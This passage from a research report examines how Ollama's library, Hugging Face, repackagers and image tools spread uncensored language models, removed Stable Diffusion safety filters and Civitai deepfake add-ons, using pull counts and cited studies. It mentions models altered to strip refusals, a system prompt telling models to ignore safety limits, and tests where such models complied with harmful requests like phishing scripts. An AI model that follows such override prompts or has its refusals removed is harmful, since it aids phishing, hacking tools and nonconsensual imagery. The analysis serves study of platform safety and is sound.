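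Llama 3.1 alone had 114.1 million pulls, so subtracting the floor barely changes its count. Together, the eight uncensored entries had 9.3% as many pulls as Llama 3.1 before the subtraction and 4.3% as many after it.

The choice of which models to call uncensored matters about as much as the floor. Four more Dolphin models don't have the word "uncensored" in their descriptions, including Dolphin 3, which had 3.8 million pulls, more than any of the eight models already counted. Adding all four raises the adjusted total from 4.9 million to about 9.8 million, or 8.6% of Llama 3.1's count. Ollama's *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023) also counted a Nous Hermes model as uncensored, although the model's current description doesn't call it that. Neither total includes uncensored models that individuals have uploaded to their own accounts.

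The pull count for Llama 3.1 is also a poor measure of how many people use it. It equals about 13 pulls for each of Ollama's 8.9 million monthly developers, and Llama 3.1 is only one of more than two hundred models. User turnover since 2024 explains part of this, but automated installations and tests probably explain much of the rest. The floor can't correct for these automated pulls because it captures only programs that treat every entry alike, and software that needs a general-purpose model will usually request a famous one.

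Automated pulls seem likely to inflate Llama 3.1's count more than those of the uncensored models, since a programmer who needs any working model for a test has little reason to pick llama2-uncensored. If so, the uncensored share of actual users is higher than 4.3%. But a few popular role-play programs that install a Dolphin model by default would have the opposite effect, and pull counts can't be used to tell whether such programs exist.

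## How far curated lists have spread uncensored language models

Ollama's library has about a dozen uncensored models, including Dolphin models that aren't labeled "uncensored". LM Studio's catalog has none with that label, and Hugging Face has thousands of uncensored models. People can therefore get one with or without a curated list. It is hard to estimate how many of those who found one through a list would have found one anyway.

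### Thousands of models that nobody selected

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 8,608 repositories of uncensored language models on Hugging Face in September 2025. Each repository usually holds one model. The repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made up less than half a percent of the two million models on the site.

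Sokhansanj found the models by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak", but also for "roleplay" and "unlock", so some of them may refuse requests as often as any other model. The search will also have missed uncensored models whose names and descriptions don't identify them as such. Download figures were missing for 837 of the repositories it found.

The top five of the 1,303 accounts received 60.6% of downloads, and the top twenty received 85.8%. (The abstract gives the 60% figure for the top 5% of accounts, apparently a mistake for the top five.) Hugging Face did not pick these accounts for a list of uncensored models. Users seem to return to uploaders they know, and the site's popularity rankings may also concentrate downloads. So if a few uncensored models dominate on Ollama too, that alone is poor evidence that Ollama's choices caused it.

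It is unclear how many of the downloads went to people with local AI tools. More than half of the repositories contain GGUF files, but Sokhansanj attributes only 2.76 million downloads to that format. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 9.2 million downloads of models from a single repackager, mradermacher, whose seven models in the paper's tests are all GGUF files. These figures come from the original October 2025 version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and the journal published a two-page correction in January 2026 that may have changed some of them.

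Hosted services matter much less for uncensored models than for ordinary ones. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found that only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, was uncensored. Most people who want an uncensored model have to download it or use a program whose developer has downloaded it.

### Testing 20 of them

Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored models and five unaltered ones. DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests and Sokhansanj revised them. GPT-5 judged the answers. Sokhansanj also judged 300 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases.

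In these tests, unaltered models complied with an average of 19.2% of requests, compared with 80.0% for uncensored models. One unaltered model, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further, complied with 39%. Without it, the unaltered average would be about 14%.

Such a large gap leaves little doubt that the alterations work, but not every request in the test was dangerous. Many concerned things that Chinese or European rules restrict, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Compliance with plainly harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Model size made no consistent difference, and a model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a good home computer, ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones.

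None of the 20 was a Dolphin model or llama2-uncensored, the models that Ollama's users are most likely to come across. Sokhansanj's selection favored large, recent models in each family, while Ollama's uncensored entries are mostly small and old. The 80% figure therefore fairly describes what is available on Hugging Face but may not apply to what people get from Ollama's library.

### Repackagers that take requests

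10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 marked 30% of them as irrelevant. Most of the rest were original uncensored models (3,471) or compressed copies of them (8,164). There were also 547 merges and 178 sets of harmful training data.

10a Labs cites another count, 11,000 uncensored models, from *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. The three studies used different search methods and definitions, so the rise in their counts from 8,608 to more than 12,000 does not measure growth.

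Three repackagers, mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364), made 52% of the compressed copies. The originals came from at least 1,055 accounts, most of which published only one. Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the 192 models from the account huihui-ai had about 1,800 in total.

LM Studio's staff pick the models they want to promote, while mradermacher takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page. Anyone who wants an uncensored model in GGUF format can ask for it there, so leaving a model out of a catalog doesn't keep it from people who look for it.

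10a Labs states that uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's output. That figure probably covers only the repositories found by the keyword search. The same table lists 6% for RichardErkhov, but 364 uncensored models out of more than 26,000 is 1.4%. Mradermacher may therefore be a general repackager that also converts many uncensored models.

Increased supply does not seem to drive use. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a new program automated the process of altering models and the rate rose to about 338. But the number of new applications on GitHub that use uncensored models had begun to climb faster several months earlier, and went from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. 10a Labs concludes that developers build on the models that are easiest to install, and credits Ollama with making some uncensored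 models easy to install.

### Why Dolphin is in so many programs

The main evidence for that conclusion is Eric Hartford's Dolphin family of models. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found, 499 (30%) use a Dolphin model. The README (the introductory text on a project's page) mentions Ollama in 43% of the applications and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to its "default availability" in Ollama's library, which lets a programmer add it with one command, and secondarily to Hartford's large output of 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face.

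Ollama lists Dolphin but does not preselect it, so the word "default" is misleading here. A programmer has to type the model's name. Listing could still have a large effect, because a short name that always works is convenient in a program that other people will install.

The 43% figure has no baseline, because 10a Labs did not count how many applications with safety-tuned models mention Ollama. If that share is also about 43%, the figure only reflects Ollama's popularity among programmers as a way to run any local model. A mention of Ollama also doesn't mean that the model came from the official library, since Ollama can run models from personal accounts and from Hugging Face.

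10a Labs also notes that the number of applications rose sharply in mid-2025, as Ollama's distribution system matured. But Dolphin's place in the library did not change at that time. In Ollama's December 2025 list, the newest Dolphin entry was 11 months old and the other seven were at least a year old. An old listing could have become more valuable as Ollama gained users. Programmers may also have been publishing more AI applications of every kind, which 10a Labs did not check.

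Dolphin had other advantages. It was one of the first well-known uncensored families, so it had years to accumulate guides and sample code. Ollama says the versions built on Mistral's models excel at coding, which would appeal to programmers. Hartford was also well known before most of the applications existed. In an August 2023 post, Ollama recommended his article on uncensored models as "a great read" and gave readers commands for trying several such models. Some of Dolphin's fame may therefore come from Ollama's publicity rather than its list.

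Comparing Dolphin with the other uncensored models that Ollama hosts could help separate the library's effect from Dolphin's own appeal. Four openly uncensored models outside the Dolphin family, including llama2-uncensored, also have short names and one-line installation. If each appeared in many applications, that would suggest the library is important, while a large lead for Dolphin would suggest that its quality or fame matters more. 10a Labs does not report how many applications these four models appear in.

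Huihui-ai's models are a partial counterexample because they have reached the most visible projects without being in Ollama's official library. Only 109 applications use them, but those applications have 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 stars (public bookmarks) that GitHub users have given to the whole set. A few popular projects could account for most of those 4,264 stars, and 10a Labs notes that many of the applications are Chinese-language chat programs.

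Some of Dolphin's 499 applications may have no connection with Ollama. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid Hartford to make a version of Dolphin, and 77 applications use either that version or the company's hosted service. If all 77 are among the 499, they make up 15% of the total.

10a Labs also doesn't know how many applications GPT-5 misclassified or missed, because no human checked its sorting. An application qualified if it integrated, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model, so a program that lists Dolphin as one of ten options counts the same as one that installs it automatically. 10a Labs searched partly by model name, which makes well-known models easier to find than obscure ones.

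Even if Dolphin leads because it is in the library, its inclusion may have affected only which uncensored model programmers used. 10a Labs considers the lack of restrictions in these applications deliberate. For example, one GitHub user built two hacking tools on an older Dolphin model. Without Dolphin in the library, that person would almost certainly have found another model that complied. People who sell such tools also tend to use the same few models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes an earlier investigation of 212 cases of malicious AI services, which identified only eight underlying models. These sellers have good reason to look beyond the models that a local AI tool shows first.

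People who use these applications may not have chosen the model themselves. 10a Labs found references to Telegram in 110 projects, and people on that messaging service can chat with a bot without knowing which model it runs on. A user of a general chatbot or a document-processing program could likewise end up using Dolphin because the developer picked it. If Ollama's list influenced that choice, it also indirectly affected everyone who installed the program.

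### The Dolphin models that don't say "uncensored"

The Dolphin entries not labeled uncensored are Dolphin 3, Dolphin Llama 3, TinyDolphin and MegaDolphin. Ollama describes Dolphin 3, by far the most popular of them, as "the ultimate general purpose local model". A newcomer looking for a general-purpose model could easily install it without realizing that it differs from Llama or Gemma in what it will refuse.

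The longer text on Ollama's page for Dolphin 3 is a sales pitch to businesses. It criticizes the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for controlling how their models behave, and says that Dolphin users instead "decide the alignment", meaning the values and limits that the model follows. A reader who knows the jargon will understand that the model has few limits of its own.

Dolphin 3's pulls on Ollama grew in a way that looks odd for a model that people find by browsing. An early copy of its Ollama page, from about January 2025, shows 17,600 pulls after 12 days, or roughly 1,500 a day. By December the total was 3.5 million, an average of more than 10,000 a day for the rest of the year. Between December and May 2026 the rate fell to about 2,000 a day, even with the automated pulls that inflated counts across the whole library. If many people did install Dolphin 3 because it looked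 like an ordinary model, it would be the clearest case of a curated list spreading a less restricted model to people who never asked for one.

Interest in a new model usually peaks soon after its release, but most of Dolphin 3's downloads came later. A popular program that installs the model, or an automated test that keeps requesting it, seems a more likely cause than new users continuing to try it out of curiosity.

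Few people seem to get Dolphin 3.0 models directly from their maker. Hugging Face's *Dolphin 3.0* collection page shows between 285 and 1,230 downloads for each of five models, probably over one month. These models are different sizes from the one in Ollama's library, and the page leaves out downloads of repackaged copies. Even so, the numbers are much lower than Ollama's, which is consistent with Ollama being the main way people get Dolphin 3.0 models.

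Dolphin 3 also still refuses some requests, and Huihui-ai has published a further altered version to remove those refusals. A person who installs Dolphin 3 by accident probably gets a model that refuses less than Llama 3.1, its base model, but more than one designed to refuse nothing.

### The same kind of model on a personal account

Huihui-ai also publishes its models on Ollama, under the personal account huihui_ai. A copy of the account's Ollama page from about April 2026 lists nearly 100 entries, almost all uncensored. Together they had about 1.8 million pulls, or 19,000 each on average, but half had fewer than 2,400.

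By comparison, Ollama's eight openly uncensored library entries averaged about 600,000 pulls each after subtracting automated pulls. The personal account's counts need no such adjustment. One of its entries had 15 tags but only 193 pulls, so whatever program pulled models throughout the official library evidently did not pull from this account.

The closest match is Dolphin 3, whose library version had 3.8 million pulls in May 2026. Ollama's page for huihui_ai's altered version shows 42,500, about a ninetieth as many. Both have eight billion weights and five tags. Users can install either with one command copied from its page, and the only extra effort for huihui_ai's version is the few more characters of an account name.

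But the two versions differ in more than placement. Huihui-ai calls its method "crude" and a proof of concept, which may discourage users. Anyone satisfied with Dolphin 3 has no need for the altered version, and programs that install Dolphin automatically will use the library name. So the large gap could have arisen even if Ollama's users never looked at the library page.

The wider comparison has similar problems:

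- **Selection.** Ollama may have added models that were already popular, in which case popularity led to the listing.
- **Age.** The library entries are mostly older, so they have had longer to collect pulls.
- **Competition.** Other personal accounts offer similar alterations of the same models, which divides the pulls among them.
- **Names.** Most of huihui_ai's entries have "abliterated" in their names, a word that beginners are unlikely to search for.

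Llama 2 Uncensored and huihui_ai's uncensored Llama 3.2 can be compared without counting the pulls the older entry gained before the newer one existed. The Llama 2 entry, which is in the library, gained about 1.1 million pulls during 2025. The Llama 3.2 entry was available for most or all of that year but had only 39,800 pulls in total by April 2026. Llama 3.2 is more than a year newer, and its small size suits ordinary laptops, so its entry should have done better if people had compared the two on quality.

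The pulls went overwhelmingly to Llama 2 Uncensored, a model that few well-informed users would have picked. This is the best evidence that Ollama's library steers people who want an uncensored model. Someone who browses the library for the word "uncensored" finds this model, and the old quickstart included a command for it. Automated installations and the model's plain name could still explain part of the difference in pulls.

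Placement does not fully explain pull counts, which also vary widely within the personal account. None of its entries is in the official library, yet the most popular has 672,800 pulls and the least popular has 87. The table compares three of huihui_ai's models with the safety-tuned originals. Pull counts for the originals come from Ollama's library list of May 2026.

| Base model | Pulls of the original | Pulls of huihui_ai's version | Uncensored pulls per 1,000 original pulls |
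|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 million | 672,800 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 36.5 million | 79,300 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 68.5 million | 39,800 | 0.6 |

The ratio of uncensored to original pulls is about 14 times as high for DeepSeek-R1 as for Llama 3.2. One reason may be that DeepSeek's models avoid topics that are politically sensitive in China, which would annoy many users elsewhere. Another is that the original Llama 3.2's pull count is unusually high because many programs and guides use it as their example. With 672,800 pulls, the uncensored DeepSeek-R1 would rank fourth among the eight openly uncensored library entries after the automated pulls are subtracted.

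An uncensored model on Hugging Face can reach a far larger audience without being on a curated list. A Hugging Face user's activity page from 2026 shows 2.77 million downloads, probably in a single month, for an uncensored version of Qwen 3.6 uploaded by the account HauhauCS. Ollama's eight openly uncensored entries gained about 4.9 million pulls over several years, after the adjustment. Hugging Face and Ollama count differently, and automated downloads may inflate the Qwen figure. But the page also shows downloads for two other uncensored Qwen 3.6 models, about 5,100 and 656,000, so such models don't automatically get high counts.

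In 2026, Qwen 3.6 was new and capable, and Ollama's library had no openly uncensored model that was both. Experienced users who follow new releases probably went straight to Hugging Face for Qwen 3.6, perhaps finding it through the site's trending list. If so, Ollama's library would mainly affect people who don't follow releases, and programs whose developers once copied a model name from it.

### From Llama 3.2 to Gemma 3 in the quickstart

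By February 2026, Ollama had changed the first command in its quickstart from Llama 3.2 to Gemma 3. In principle, researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, comparing pulls before and after a change that was made for other reasons. If many newcomers copy the command, Gemma 3's pulls should have risen faster after the change and Llama 3.2's more slowly.

The public figures allow only a crude form of this test. In a copy of Ollama's library from about September 2025, Gemma 3 had 15.9 million pulls and Llama 3.1, which was not the quickstart example in either version, had 102.2 million. By 9 May 2026, Gemma 3 had 36.5 million and Llama 3.1 had 114.1 million. The table converts these totals into average monthly pulls since each model's release.

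| Model | Release to September 2025 | September 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2.7 million a month | 2.6 million a month |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.6 million a month | 1.5 million a month |

Gemma 3's pulls held almost steady in its second half-year, while Llama 3.1's fell by 80% over the same period. Models normally lose users as newer ones appear, so a place in the quickstart could have offset a decline in Gemma 3's pulls. A strong quickstart effect is therefore possible even though Gemma 3's pulls did not speed up.

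Other explanations are equally plausible. Gemma 3 is eight months younger than Llama 3.1, so its decline may have come later. Ollama also updated the Gemma entry in that period and added a version that runs on Ollama's servers. The automated pulls of early 2026 matter less, since they would have added fewer than a million pulls to each model's count.

The date of the change is also too vague. If Ollama switched to Gemma before September 2025, both columns include months with Gemma as the example. A proper test would need weekly pull counts for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 before and after a known date. Ollama has that data and could also count how many new installations downloaded each model first.

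Even a clear result would cover only two safety-tuned models. It would show how many people accept whatever model the quickstart offers, but not how they would react to an uncensored one. Some people who would copy a command for Google's model might hesitate to copy one that ends in "uncensored".

### What 175,000 exposed servers run

A pull count doesn't show whether anyone kept the model. *Silent Brothers* comes closer to showing this because it examines the models on people's machines. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked on it with Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 hosts (internet addresses) where Ollama answered requests from strangers.

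By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. It becomes reachable from outside if someone changes one setting, deliberately or by following a guide without understanding the risk. The scan therefore missed everyone who left the setting alone, presumably including most people who chat with a model on a laptop. About a third of the hosts it found ran on computers that large cloud companies rent to businesses and programmers.

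Machines that stay online also dominate the scan. The 13% of hosts that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of the observations, while 36% of hosts appeared only once. Home internet addresses often change, so one machine may count as several hosts. A stranger who finds an open server can also add models to it, so the owner may not have chosen every model on it.

People who run uncensored models could be over- or underrepresented. Someone who writes explicit fiction and values privacy has good reason to block outside access to their machine, while someone who sets up an uncensored chatbot for others has to make it reachable.

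The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order. The ranking was the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online, so always-on machines did not distort it. This does not mean that tastes stayed the same all year. Many hosts had several models, and 40,694 had both Llama and Qwen2.

The family names in these rankings appear to describe only a model's internal design, so the rankings are consistent with almost any mix of safety-tuned models from large companies and uncensored ones. Ollama labels both llama2-uncensored and Dolphin 3 as "llama", so both would add to Llama's lead in the scan. DeepSeek-R1's smaller versions, which are based on Llama and Qwen, would likewise count toward those families.

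SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, with a standard system prompt that tells the model to ignore safety limits. This is a poor measure of how many hosts have uncensored models. Llama2-uncensored has no preset system prompt, and Dolphin 3's prompt only describes it as a helpful assistant, so neither would have been counted. The count would also have missed any host whose prompt was not visible from outside. Some of the 201 hosts, however, may run safety-tuned models that refuse despite the prompt.

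The scan is more informative about compression. It found the 4-bit format Q4_K_M on 48% of hosts, and 4-bit formats of all kinds made up 72% of the compression levels observed, compared with 19% for 16-bit. Many of Ollama's entries use Q4_K_M by default, so we would expect this pattern if most people accept the default.

SentinelLABS attributes the pattern to limited memory, which is surely part of the explanation. Many people would choose 4 bits even after comparing the options. But the 4-bit format Q4_K_M was also the most common on university machines and at large cloud companies, where more memory is often available. At least some of those users probably kept the preset precision because nothing prompted them to change it.

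## Image-generation tools and their bundled models and filters

A language model in Ollama is one set of weights with a few settings, but a local image tool combines several models to make each picture. The user may have chosen only one of them, and the others come from the tool's defaults, an add-on or an online guide.

### The parts of an image generator

Stable Diffusion is the best-known family of open-weight image models, and its popular early versions date from 2022. Programmers often run it with diffusers, a software library from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, a guide to that library, making a picture involves these steps:

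1. A text encoder with 123 million weights turns the user's description into numbers.
2. A larger model with 860 million weights starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, normally in 50 rounds, using those numbers as a guide.
3. A decoder turns the result into a picture.
4. A safety checker estimates whether the picture could be offensive or harmful.

The two main models together have fewer than a billion weights, so they fit on an ordinary gaming computer.

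Many users then add helper models. The most common is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that adjusts the base model to draw a particular style, object or person without replacing its weights. Others enlarge a picture, fill in missing areas or find faces. *ComfyUI Model Collection (SDXL)*, one user's set of files for ComfyUI and a later Stable Diffusion model, lists seven kinds of helper model, none of which is a safety filter.

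### The original safety filter

The safety checker screens images much as a guard model screens text, but it came with the original Stable Diffusion and needed no separate download.

According to Boykis (2022), the filter converts each finished picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, then compares this with 17 fixed lists, each representing a sensitive concept. If the match with any of them is too close, the user sees a black box instead of the picture.

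The filter runs after the base model has generated a picture, so it can only withhold the result. A program that skips the filter produces the same pictures with nothing blocked. The filter also can't detect whether a person in the picture is real or agreed to appear, so it can block a nude but not a clothed deepfake (a realistic fake image of an identifiable person).

The main tools have treated this filter very differently.

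| Tool | What happened to the filter | Default with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| diffusers | Still one of the model's standard parts | On |
| AUTOMATIC1111 | Once a setting, which was off; removed in December 2022 | Absent, with optional extensions |
| ComfyUI | No sign of a built-in version | Apparently absent |

In diffusers, the setting that requires a safety checker is on by default. The library reports whether the checker found "not-safe-for-work" content in each picture it returns. In its *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines*, Hugging Face lists deepfakes and sexual content among the library's risks and accepts a responsibility to anticipate them, which may be why the checker has stayed.

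AUTOMATIC1111 is a free program, named after its pseudonymous author, that lets people run Stable Diffusion from a page in their browser. On 10 December 2022, AUTOMATIC deleted the program's NSFW filter in the code change *remove NSFW filter and its dependency* and told anyone who still wanted it to look among the program's extensions. The filter had been off by default, so newcomers were already getting unfiltered pictures. The change mostly affected people who wanted a filter, who now had to find and install one. They may also have to turn it on, since one such extension, jovijovi's *NSFW filter*, is off by default.

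AUTOMATIC gave no reason in the note for removing the filter. The same change dropped an outside software package that only the filter seems to have needed, so AUTOMATIC may have been tidying the code rather than acting on a view about censorship.

The evidence on ComfyUI is thinner, but a chain of steps there has no filter unless someone includes one.

Even in diffusers, the default depends on the model. On Hugging Face's forum, users of Stable Diffusion 2.1 asked *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, which suggests that the filter was not active there. Its developer, Stability AI, had tried to make the model itself safer by removing explicit images from the training data, chiefly to prevent images of child abuse, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open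 model could safely be trained on images of children or on explicit images, but not both, though some users objected to the removal.

Removing training data is more effective than adding a filter because users can't restore the missing knowledge by changing a setting. They can still restore it with further training or keep using an older model.

A third approach, Safe Stable Diffusion, steers the model away from a list of subjects while it generates an image. The list, shown in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, includes hate, violence and nudity, and users can edit it. This protection applies only when users load Safe Stable Diffusion by name.

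The makers of an image tool therefore have more control over safety than the makers of Ollama or LM Studio do. If Ollama's developers deleted every optional safety feature, Llama 3.1 would still refuse many harmful requests, because its safety tuning is in the weights. When AUTOMATIC deleted one short file and a setting from an image tool, many of its users lost the only safeguard they could have switched on.

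### Helper models that arrive automatically

By the measure that Longpre and colleagues prefer, the most downloaded model in Hugging Face's history is adetailer, a set of small models that detect faces, hands, people and clothes but don't generate images or text. It had 2.9% of all downloads between 2020 and 2025, narrowly ahead of Google's language model BERT.

Early image generators often drew faces and hands badly. ADetailer, an extension for AUTOMATIC1111, finds these in a finished picture, marks the area and has the base model redraw it. Bing-su notes in *ADetailer* that the extension is developed and tested only with AUTOMATIC1111 and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

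After a user installs the extension, its code automatically downloads the detectors from Hugging Face. The download count therefore measures how many people wanted better faces and how often their software contacted the server. Hardly any of these users will have compared different face detectors.

Another set of detectors, yolo-world-mirror, had 2.4% of all downloads. PromptLayer's *YOLO World Mirror* attributes it to the same developer, Bingsu, and ADetailer offers models of that type, so the extension probably fetches these files too. The two sets make up all of Bingsu's 5.3% share, so one person with a popular extension has more downloads than Meta or OpenAI.

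ADetailer also shows that AUTOMATIC1111's lack of a filter has little to do with computing power. ADetailer's users already run an extra model to inspect every finished picture, and the safety checker works at the same stage. The extension's author could have distributed a safety filter to them in the same way, and most would presumably have kept it, at least until it blocked a picture they wanted.

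Image files also stand out among newer uploads. The table lists the five most downloaded models uploaded to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025.

| Model | What it is | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | A language model | 2.8% |
| stable-diffusion-v1-5 | A copy of a 2022 image model | 2.4% |
| flux_text_encoders | Text encoders for Flux, a newer image model | 1.2% |
| Wan_2.1_ComfyUI_repackaged | A video model converted for ComfyUI | 1.2% |
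| stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive | Another copy of the 2022 image model | 1.1% |

Flux's text encoders can't make a picture on their own, but people download them because Flux won't run without them. ComfyUI users download whichever copy is named in their instructions.

It is less clear that ComfyUI downloads such files automatically. RunComfy's *ComfyUI AutoDownloadModels* describes an add-on that fetches models from Hugging Face so that users don't have to download them manually. The add-on would be unnecessary if ComfyUI always did this itself. Many of the downloads in the table probably came from people who chose to click a link in a guide or a ready-made workflow, where someone else had selected the file.

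### How Stable Diffusion 1.5 came back

The New York company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, ABC News reported the next day in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer actively maintained.

Runway also faced outside pressure over a lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train the model, contained links to sexual images of children. The observatory also found that the model was the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, later asked Runway why the model was still public, and it disappeared days later.

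IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), written by AI safety experts, reports their belief that their questions to the companies led to the model's removal. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down, and Runway did not reply. The timing supports this explanation, but Runway has not confirmed it.

The model had over 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the month before its removal, more than any other image generator there. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, kept its copy and said it would act only on evidence of misuse.

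Anyone with the file on disk could still use it, but the address "runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" now returned an error. Programs and guides had pointed to that address, including the examples in Hugging Face's own guide to diffusers. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, wanted the model for AUTOMATIC1111 and thought the problem was a license form. Another member explained that the repository was gone and gave the address of a replacement with the same content. muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, posted a similar warning.

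The replacement was online by 7 September, nine days after the removal. It belongs to a one-member account that describes its contents as "legacy deprecated" models. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* showed 3.77 million downloads for it in April 2025, probably over one month. That is more than 60% of the original's figure before its removal, not counting the other copies.

By November 2025, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for the model. Downloads of the same account's companion model for filling in parts of a picture fell from 3.31 million to 476,000 over the same seven months. A program that had been requesting the file probably stopped, since millions of people are unlikely to have lost interest that quickly.

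The copies rank among the most downloaded new models partly because Longpre and colleagues count only downloads in a model's first year. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was nearly two years old when Runway removed it, so its downloads had already stopped counting. The copies had new creation dates, which made a 2022 model appear to be one of the successes of 2025. ZXC172's card for one archive copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes it as "several major generational upgrades behind".

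The numbers still reflected real demand, because years of guides, extensions and LoRAs depended on this particular base model, and a better one could not simply replace it. A deleted language model might be easier to replace, since most programs that use Llama 3.2 would also work with Gemma 3. Runway's decision would also have mattered less if the model had been in Ollama's library. Ollama hosts its own copies, so its install command still works after a developer deletes a model from Hugging Face.

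The case is poor evidence on whether people would accept a safer substitute. Hugging Face was encouraging people to use Safe Stable Diffusion at the time, but anyone who got the error could find a link to an identical copy of the old model and switch to it by changing only the address. A fairer test would have been to put a safer model at the old address and count how many users left.

### Deepfake add-ons on Civitai

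In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied add-ons that let an image model draw a specific real person. They collected all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80% were LoRAs. An initial check suggested that almost all of the models were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people.

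The tag is misleading because some of the people depicted were barely known. More than 1,100 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on two sites by hand, leaving out those with very few downloads.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion versions examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
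| Deepfake models among them | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux versions examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Deepfake models among them | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96% of these deepfake models depicted women. The difference between the sites is partly due to sampling, since the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs and the Hugging Face sample included other kinds of model. But the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it, at least for Stable Diffusion.

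Nobody knows how many of the downloads led to sexual images. Users create their images in private, and Hawkins and colleagues made none with the models, for ethical reasons. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and only 0.2% had the tag "nude". These figures may understate sexual use, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers a reason to avoid explicit tags. Fourteen of the 100 most downloaded models depicted adult-film performers, which is better evidence of what some users wanted.

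At the time, Civitai prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but the rule applied only to the sample pictures on a model's page. A model that could produce such pictures was allowed if its samples followed the rule. Hugging Face's written rules were stricter and banned any content published without the consent of the people in it, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 deepfake models there.

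Popularity rankings probably had a limited effect on which of these add-ons people downloaded. The 100 most popular had 1.4 million downloads, less than 10% of the total, while the other 34,000 or so averaged about 390 each. People who want pictures of a particular actress or acquaintance will search for that person rather than browse the rankings. Rankings and tags may matter more earlier, when a visitor who came for landscapes discovers that such add-ons exist.

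Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive for the makers either. Tips for all the "Celebrity" models came to about $1,500, or four cents per model. Some makers may have earned more from commissions, since Civitai also let users offer payment for content they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 14 months of these public requests and found that most were for tools to steer image models. A person who couldn't find a suitable add-on in the rankings could pay someone to make one.

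Civitai tightened its rules in two stages in 2025, starting with how content was ranked and paid for. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site would stop users from earning money on the likenesses of real people and make that content harder to find. These changes would have been a useful test of how much ranking matters, but they did not last long enough to give a clear result.

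In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* cites new laws and pressure from payment companies as the reasons. Civitai had just lost its credit card processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The ban closed the gap that Hawkins and colleagues had described, and it appears to be the site's latest change to its rule on models of real people.

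Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models, and users made copies in that time. They organized on the chat service Discord and moved the files to Hugging Face, where 404 Media later found 5,000 of them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai by the end of 2024. More copies may exist in private, but most of the add-ons do not seem to have reappeared in the Hugging Face collection.

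People are also less likely to come across a partial archive on another site than a tag on the site where they already go for image models. The ban therefore probably reduced use among casual users more than among determined ones, though no download figures for the copies are available to confirm this.

A high place in a list would probably attract many more additional users to an uncensored language model than to any single deepfake add-on. A deepfake add-on is useful only to someone interested in the person it depicts, so demand is spread over thousands of files. One uncensored language model can serve nearly everyone who wants fewer refusals, and most of those people have no particular model in mind.

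## Platform rules, warning labels and removals

In 2025 Civitai banned a class of image add-ons. No large distributor of language models has banned uncensored ones, though a platform can permit a model without helping users find it. Hugging Face and Ollama host uncensored models, LM Studio's search leads to them, and GitHub hosts programs that make or use them.

### What each platform allows

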